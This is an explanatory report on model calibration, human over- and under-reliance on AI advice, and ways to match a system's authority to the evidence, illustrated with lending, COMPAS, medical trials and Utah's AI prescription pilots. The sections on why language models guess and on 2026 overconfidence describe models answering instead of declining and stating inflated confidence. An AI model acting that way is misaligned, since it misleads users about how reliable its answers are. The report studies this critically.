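Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay victims if a small developer goes bankrupt after its program has injured hundreds of people, but it doesn't make their claims easier to prove. In 2020, the European Parliament recommended combining it with strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, limited to €2 million for death or injury. Insurers might also demand logs and tests before they sell a policy, although they would need data on past losses to set sensible prices.

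EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles, such as hit-and-run victims. A similar fund could pay the victims of an AI agent that nobody can trace to an owner. Other developers would presumably have to finance it, and it would give the untraceable owner no more reason to be careful.

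## Calibration of models and of the people who rely on them

A lender that keeps good logs can use them to trace a single refusal, and also to compare thousands of old estimates of default risk with what the borrowers later did. The model is *calibrated* if about 20% of the borrowers with a 20% estimate default, about 40% of those with a 40% estimate default, and so on.

The people and rules around a model can be miscalibrated too. A loan officer may rely on the estimate too much or too little, for example by treating an accurate 20% as a near-certain default. The lender's 25% cutoff may also give the estimate more authority than the evidence supports. These faults can occur separately. An officer may rightly distrust a bad model and still have to follow it, because her manager allows her only one exception a week.

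### A thousand borrowers

Suppose the lender tests its model by granting loans to 1,000 applicants regardless of the model's estimates and waiting to see who defaults. It needs a trial like this, or records from before it used the model, because it can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid.

| Estimate | Borrowers | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0 points |
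| 20% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 10 points |
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 points |

The usual summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It averages the gaps, counting each band in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of borrowers in band b, N is the total number, p_b is the average estimate in the band and y_b is the share who defaulted. For this model the sum is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 5 percentage points.

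A developer could truthfully advertise an average gap of 5 points, although the gap is 20 points in the band where the lender refuses loans. That 20-point gap may matter to an officer considering an exception, but the lender's policy would refuse these applicants whether their default risk is 40% or 60%. The 10-point gap does more damage because applicants with a 20% estimate default 30% of the time, so the lender approves 300 loans that its 25% limit should have excluded. An auditor should check the estimates near the cutoff most closely.

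ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, note that the ECE also depends on how the tester draws the bands. Opposite errors within a band cancel out. The 600 borrowers in the 5% band might be 300 employees, of whom 6 defaulted, and 300 self-employed people, of whom 24 did. The true rates would be 2% and 8%, yet the table would show no gap.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful either. In the trial, 180 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, so a model that gave everyone an 18% chance of default would be perfectly calibrated. But it would put every applicant below the 25% limit and wouldn't help the officer tell them apart.

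The *Brier score* shows this. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the estimate and y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, so lower is better. Giving every borrower an estimate of 18% scores 0.148, while the lender's miscalibrated model scores 0.123. If the lender corrects the model by reading 20% as 30% and 40% as 60%, the score improves to 0.116. This correction is easy because the model had ranked the three groups correctly and only its estimates were wrong.

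### Why calibration does not travel

Calibration depends on the population as well as the model. Suppose the lender makes that correction and then lends to 100 fruit pickers, each with an estimated default risk of 30%. Only 14 default. The 30% band now contains 400 borrowers and 104 defaults, a rate of 26%, and the ECE for all 1,100 borrowers is about 1.5 points. That ECE looks excellent, but the estimate for the pickers is more than twice their actual default rate and would normally get all of them refused.

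A separate table for pickers would reveal the error. With 14 defaults in 100 loans, the true default rate is probably between 9% and 22%, so even this small trial is enough to reject a rate of 30%, though a trial with only 20 pickers would be too small to do so.

Populations also change over time, as when a recession raises default rates. Users may know little about where a tool's evidence comes from. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes physicians who trusted a program for outlining the colon in medical images. Its developers had tested it on images from three machines, and the physicians probably did not know what those tests left out.

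### The COMPAS dispute

A model that is well calibrated for two groups can still treat them very differently. This was the issue in a dispute about COMPAS, the risk score used in the *Loomis* case.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% had received a medium or high risk rating. Among white defendants who did not reoffend, the figure was 23.5%. COMPAS's developer, then called Northpointe, replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides could be right, as two invented groups of 1,000 defendants show:

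| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500, of whom 250 reoffend | 100, of whom 50 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 500, of whom 50 reoffend | 900, of whom 90 reoffend |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high | 250 of 700 (36%) | 50 of 860 (6%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low | 50 of 300 (17%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |

In both groups, people rated high have a 50% risk of reoffending and people rated low have a 10% risk, so the ratings are calibrated. But among people who won't reoffend, those in group A are six times as likely to be rated high as those in group B.

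In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why this happens:

false alarm rate = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

The false alarm rate is the share of non-reoffenders who receive a high rating. If two groups reoffend at different rates, but the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each group and the same share of its high ratings prove right, then the groups' false alarm rates must differ unless the high ratings are never wrong. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016.

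A court could equalise the false alarms by using different cutoffs for the two groups, but then it would treat people with the same risk differently. The theorem can't be used to decide which unfairness is worse. It also assumes the records are accurate, so skewed arrest data would make the measured r wrong. A lender faces the same choice whenever two groups of applicants default at different rates.

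### Why language models guess

A language model has two kinds of confidence: the probabilities it uses to pick each fragment of text, and any figure, such as "90% sure", that it writes in its answer. Most users see only the written figure.

The probabilities that GPT-4 computed for answers to multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score highly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the OpenAI chart that shows this.

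Some errors arise in the first stage of training because certain facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts is at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

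Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. A developer that wants a high ranking has a reason to train its model to guess.

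Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, the same as for declining, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

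The argument explains well why models answer when they should decline. It explains less well why a model writes "90% sure" beside a guess, because most of these tests ignore stated confidence. Reward training may cause that overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while methods that optimise a reward make them overconfident.

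Some tests now penalise wrong answers but not refusals. In one such ranking from late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%), but Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%). A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, was close behind at 8%, presumably because it often declined to answer. A lender that chooses a model by accuracy alone may not get the one that is best at declining questions it would get wrong.

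### How overconfident models were in 2026

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). They removed 13 that had already been solved or had faulty wording. On the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error was 51 percentage points. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by estimating 50% every time.

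Settling nine open conjectures is impressive. The design makes the model's judgement look somewhat worse than it is, because keeping only the problems that look promising means keeping many whose promise was overestimated. But this selection is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The estimates were still somewhat informative. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide where to start, while reading "at least 75%" as roughly one in four.

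Results are better on ordinary questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Assigning 25% to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). One volunteer is weak evidence of how models compare with people in general.

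Much of the variation in calibration is explained by how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern also seen in people. This pattern would arise if confidence followed difficulty only loosely. In one test, which asked models to guess a person's age at death, they gave themselves an average 34.2% chance of being within a year, while official life tables implied 9.6%.

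A deployer can correct overconfidence with a table of its own cases, as the lender did with its 20% band, but only if the model is right more often when its confidence is higher. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six models on judging an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. A correction table can't fix that, so the deployer should ignore stated confidence for such a task.

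### Relying too much and too little

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two ways that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without adequate checking, leads to over-reliance. A user makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an omission error by failing to act because the system didn't prompt her. For example, a loan officer makes an omission error if she ignores an obviously forged payslip because the model didn't flag it.

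A reviewer can do harm even when her judgement is better than chance. Suppose a system's advice is right in 90 of 100 cases. If the reviewer catches 3 of the 10 errors but also overrides 9 of the right answers, 84 decisions end up right, 6 fewer than without her.

She overrides 30% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones, so she can partly tell them apart, but there are nine times as many right answers to spoil. If the system were right in only 50 of 100 cases, the same reviewer would catch 15 errors and spoil 5 right answers, raising the number of correct decisions to 60. Her overrides raise accuracy only if the system is right less than 75% of the time, and above that they lower it. A lender that buys a better model should therefore check whether its old review procedure still helps. This count treats all errors as equal, though, and catching three catastrophic errors may justify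 introducing nine small ones.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with real doctors. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

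Under-reliance led to more wrong answers than the false reliance emphasized in the study's title. Doctors kept a wrong answer in 61 decisions where the model had the right one, and gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in 17. The published counts also imply that the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The doctors did much better with the model's help than before, but not as well as if they had always accepted its answer.

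The sources that the model cited seem to have influenced doctors toward both correct and wrong answers. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer in 77% of cases when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% when they didn't. Doctors who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported a wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they didn't. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random, so a doctor who already found the wrong answer plausible may have read the source more generously.

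Experiments like this can count good and bad reliance because the experimenters know the right answers. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have no knowable right answer, and that even the question to be decided may not be settled. For example, a loan officer might do better to offer a smaller loan, which isn't possible if the only choices are to accept or reject the AI's advice.

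A good record of reliance does not prove good judgement either. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) point out in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a user may accept correct advice after checking the evidence or merely because the screen makes it look authoritative. Until the model starts to fail, an officer who relies on appearance will look just as competent as one who checks the evidence.

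### The argument for a human in the loop

Organisations often defend a risky system by saying that a human makes the final decision. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The system will sometimes be wrong.
2. A person reviews each output before it takes effect.
3. That person has enough time, can recognise an error, has information other than the system's output, and is willing to disagree.
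4. So the reviewer will correct the errors, and the system is safe to use.

The conclusion is too strong even if every premise holds, because reviewers add their own errors. The third premise, which usually goes unstated, is the most likely to be false.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which few laws mention by name. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies people at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for credit decisions.

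Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. He wants agencies to first justify using an algorithm and then show evidence that their proposed oversight works. Article 14 is more demanding than many of the policies he criticised, since it requires oversight to be effective. But it doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch, and being aware of a bias doesn't remove it.

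### Whether reviewers have what the argument requires

If a loan officer has eighty files to clear by Friday and checking each one against the bank statements takes 15 minutes, she needs 20 hours for the checking alone. Difficulty makes the problem worse because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

A good system also gives the officer little practice at spotting errors. If one estimate in 1,000 contains a serious error, she sees one about every 12 weeks. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much the evidence justifies. They hypothesize that months of satisfactory use increase reliance, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They don't measure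 this, but it fits the officer's position.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a working product's would probably be, so the figures show how strong the effect can be rather than how often it occurs in clinics.

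Training in AI isn't enough to prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The group that got correct advice from ChatGPT on six cases scored 84.9%, while the group that got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six scored 73.3%.

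A reviewer can't correct a model's score without information beyond the score itself. A loan officer can catch a missed payment that was recorded in error because she has bank statements the model never saw. But access to evidence doesn't guarantee a correction. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had the mammograms in front of them and were still swayed by the AI's incorrect suggestions.

A reviewer can also compromise the independence of a chatbot's opinion by sharing her own first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model may repeat a doctor's own suggestion as though it came from a separate analysis. If a loan officer tells a chatbot that she suspects fraud and then asks for its opinion, its agreement is weak evidence that she is right.

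The lender makes its officer justify an exception but not a refusal, so following the model is always less work and she has less reason to disagree with it. If others then blame her for the model's mistakes, they are holding her responsible for decisions she had little freedom to change.

People may also have doubts and not act on them. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on themselves and little on the AI.

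In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found them no more inclined to follow the algorithm's advice than the human expert's. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them warier than usual.

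The value of human review therefore depends on the reviewers, their workload and how good the system already is. A deployer can measure it. The lender could mix files with known mistakes into its officers' normal work and count how many of the mistakes they catch and how many correct estimates they override. Without such a test, the fact that a human makes the final decision is not evidence that the procedure is safe.

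### Warnings, explanations and forced reflection

An obvious way to improve reliance is to tell users what a system can't do. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) tested this on 418 people in the UK without medical training. Each saw 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, each with a risk score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the model. The introduction they got beforehand varied by group. One group saw no examples, others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and one also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the result.

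Only that last warning had a reliable effect, and it was small. It changed how people rated individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples. It did not change their general trust in the system once the researchers accounted for how trusting people were to begin with. Whether the examples showed the model at its best or its worst made no difference. Which 15 cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction.

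Participants' trust also didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases, but they could hardly have learned when to trust the system, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. The study also measured trust, so it doesn't show whether the warning would have changed anyone's decision to see a doctor. Even a direct warning can fail. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice after hearing that the system was unreliable.

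Explanations have a mixed record. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians short case descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced this to about 62%, and adding an image that highlighted what the model had used raised it only to 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the explanations "did not eliminate this effect". Some highlighted areas were plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the clinicians mostly missed this clue that the model was unreliable. An explanation can therefore accurately show what a model used and still not help the person who reads it. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results than try to win users' trust with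 explanations.

The evidence for forced reflection is somewhat better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made people slow down before using an AI's advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. This reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did, and people who already enjoy thinking hard benefited most. However, participants liked these designs least, so loan officers at a lender that adopts them will probably look for ways around them.

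Having reviewers decide before they see a model's advice does not always stop them from abandoning correct answers. The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues recorded their own answers before they saw the model's, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. The procedure does ensure a record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the advice, so a deployer can later count how often the system improved the reviewer's judgement and how often it made it worse.

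### When people and AI do better together

People working with AI can outperform people alone, but it is much harder for them to outperform both people alone and AI alone. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

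Recent medical trials mostly show that doctors do better with AI than without it, which is easier to achieve than outperforming the AI alone. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed patients better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they got it before or after forming their own view. They did not clearly beat the AI alone. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they used AI as a second reader. According to the article, the least experienced doctors may benefit most from correct alerts but also be the most harmed by wrong ones.

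AI isn't always more accurate than the person using it, though an agency that had read only the medical studies might expect it to be. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of a risk score for people awaiting trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing the score's recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse.

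The largest success so far comes from Swedish breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with AI-supported screening in about 106,000 women. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, so radiologists spent more of their time on the images most likely to show cancer. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work.

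## Matching a system's authority to the evidence

The AI in the Swedish trial influenced how many radiologists read each mammogram, but it never cleared a woman by itself. A hospital that wanted the AI to dismiss the least suspicious images without a human reader would need new evidence, because the trial didn't test that. The main remedies for miscalibrated deployment follow the same principle, that a system's permitted uses should expand only as evidence accumulates that it is reliable in them, and should narrow when that evidence weakens.

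To apply the principle, someone has to write down the task, the population, the acceptable error, the fallback if the system fails or stops, and who may stop it. An approval of the lender's model for "permanent employees", for example, would not have covered the fruit pickers.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and they get a treatment plan 10 to 15 minutes later, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). State rules would normally prevent this, but Utah's AI office can relax such a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces it agrees.

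The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company's announcement between them cover all five points:

- *Task.* The app may diagnose low-risk acne and choose among pre-approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not order any oral drug.
- *Population.* Patients must be adults in Utah. The app has to block or refer anyone who has severe acne, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has a known reason to avoid the drugs.
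- *Acceptable error.* To advance a stage, the app needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", which are cases the rules required it to block or refer. The company adds that there must be no serious adverse events.
- *Fallback.* A physician takes over any case the app can't handle, and patients can ask for one at any time.
- *Who may stop it.* The state can end the agreement whenever it likes, for any reason. A severe adverse event pauses the app's independent prescribing and brings back physician review of every case.

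In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, which covers up to 500, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reads a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews followed by weekly samples for the later stages, but the state and the company both describe the sample as monthly.

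The fallback is easy to promise while the app is small. If the app were issuing 5,000 prescriptions a month when a patient had a severe reaction, going back to physician review of every case would take 250 hours a month, at three minutes each. A company that hasn't kept enough physicians available would have to turn patients away.

Responsibility doesn't shift to the software as its authority grows. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. This protects patients, but in the third stage about nine in ten prescriptions will carry the name of a physician who may never have seen them, which is uncomfortably close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

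### What 100 or 500 clean cases can show

Suppose that reviewers find no errors in n independent cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean cases the bound is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. The zero is an assumption for the arithmetic, and neither the company nor the state has reported it.

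The state's test also allows some errors. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the 95% requirement and put the upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 10%. An app with a true disagreement rate of 8% would have about an 18% chance of passing. The state describes agreement across "hundreds of cases" on its page, but the company's first stage has only 100 patients. With 300 cases, the same app's chance of passing would fall to about 3%.

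Reviewers who see the app's suggestion first may also agree with it when it is wrong, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did. If physicians notice only half of the errors, 500 cases with no noticed errors show an error rate below 1.2% rather than 0.6%.

Severe harms may be too rare for the pilot to detect. If the app seriously injured one patient in 2,000, the chance of seeing no such injury among 500 patients would be 78%. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 cases without a serious injury. Utah's short drug list is therefore more important than its case counts, because the state can use it to exclude the drugs most likely to cause severe harm.

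The bound also applies only to patients like those in the count. If 25 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see, and the app makes no mistakes with them, the upper bound for that group is still about 11%. People who download a new skin app may also be younger and healthier than later users. And the cases have to be independent. If the app misreads one brand of phone camera, it may make no mistakes until that phone becomes popular and then make hundreds.

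Updates weaken the evidence too. If the company replaces the model after 400 patients, only the last 100 of the 500 used the new version, so the bound goes back to 3% unless someone can show that the change couldn't have affected prescriptions.

The third stage may miss a moderate decline. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a 10% sample will miss all five in about six months out of ten. The state's main protection then is the review of every reported side effect, which depends on patients noticing and reporting them.

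Utah has already corrected one mistake of this kind. In a separate pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The AI could originally advance to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions. If all 250 were free of errors, the upper bound on that group's error rate would be 1.2%.

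In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the renewal pilot and complained that the state had made the agreement without consulting it. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused to halt the pilot. The board's chair told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the pilot's drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. A good average over 190 drugs could easily hide a bad record on blood thinners. The state has since begun discussing proposals with a working group of the board.

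### A sepsis warning that failed outside its tests

*Local validation* means testing a system on the deployer's own cases before relying on it. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues, evaluates the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

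Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert level the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. According to Epic's documents, a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63%, compared with the 50% expected from random scores.

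Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. That is a fair criticism of the study, but it also supports local validation, because a hospital that skipped validation would have had no way to notice the problem. Epic later overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data.

A system needs repeated testing, since patients and practices change. A hospital can compare alerts with diagnoses every month, but a lender has to wait longer. If its model predicts a 10% default rate for 1,000 loans, the lender should expect about 100 defaults, and more than about 120 would be a strong sign of trouble. But it may have used the model for another year by the time it has counted the defaults. It can get an earlier warning by watching for changes in the applications, such as a sudden rise in applicants who have been in their job for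 less than a year.

### Planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and normally reviews later changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Reviewing each such change is awkward for learned models, which developers want to refit often. A change in the law in December 2022 allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

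For the lung-scan program in the earlier example, a plan might allow refitting on images from a new scanner if the new version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test scans as the old one. The developer shouldn't keep reusing that set, because if 20 useless updates each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

None of this helps if the FDA doesn't review the product. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot. Utah can waive only its own rules. For prescription renewals, the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

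### Model risk in banks

American banking supervisors were dealing with this problem long before the current wave of AI. SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defines *model risk* as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. Applying the lender's formula to the fruit pickers counts as misuse, since the formula was sound for the people it was fitted to.

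The guidance divides validation into three parts. The bank checks whether the model's design and data make sense for the purpose, monitors whether it still works as intended, and compares its predictions with actual outcomes. People who didn't build the model should do much of this work, and they need enough skill and standing in the bank to get a bad model changed. Supervisors call this "effective challenge". A bank that buys a model is still responsible for validating it, even if the vendor keeps the formula secret.

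The federal banking agencies replaced this guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps the main ideas but gives banks more freedom to match their effort to the risk. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing quickly, so it covers a credit model made of several hundred decision trees but not a chatbot that recommends which applicants to refuse. Banks still have a general duty to manage their risks, but they most need advice on systems like the chatbot.

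### Articles 9, 15 and 72 of the AI Act

The AI Act divides the same work among three articles. Under Article 9, the developer of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. The developer must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, so that it can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

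Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. If a system keeps learning in use, the developer must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. A lender that retrains its model only on the loans it granted has a similar problem.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after the sale, including data from deployers, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 26, deployers must also monitor the system, and must suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

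These articles set no numerical thresholds. The developer decides what is "appropriate", guided by technical standards. For credit models, the developer will normally also assess its own compliance. Until the duties start in December 2027, nobody can say whether authorities will accept an overall accuracy figure or ask for separate figures on groups such as seasonal workers.

### When a system must abstain

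A deployer can also limit a system's authority by making it refer difficult cases to a person. Utah's hard stops are fixed rules of this kind. The app must refer a pregnant patient however confident its model is, so the rule works even if the model is poorly calibrated, as long as the patient's answers are true.

Another method is to refer cases in which the system is too uncertain. C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If referral reliably leads to the right answer, the system should refer a case whenever

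chance of error > cost of a referral / cost of an error

Suppose a physician's review costs $20 and a wrong acne cream costs the patient $400 in irritation and lost time. The app should then refer any case with more than a 5% chance of error. For a blood thinner that could cause $40,000 in harm, the threshold would be 0.05%. No current system's probabilities are likely to be accurate enough for that threshold, which is a good reason to keep such drugs off the list.

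Uncertainty thresholds can also be unfair. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found that letting a model abstain usually raised its average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups. A model that is confidently wrong about fruit pickers won't refer their applications to the loan officer, who will spend her time on borderline office workers instead. An auditor should therefore check each group's error rate among the cases the system decided without referral.

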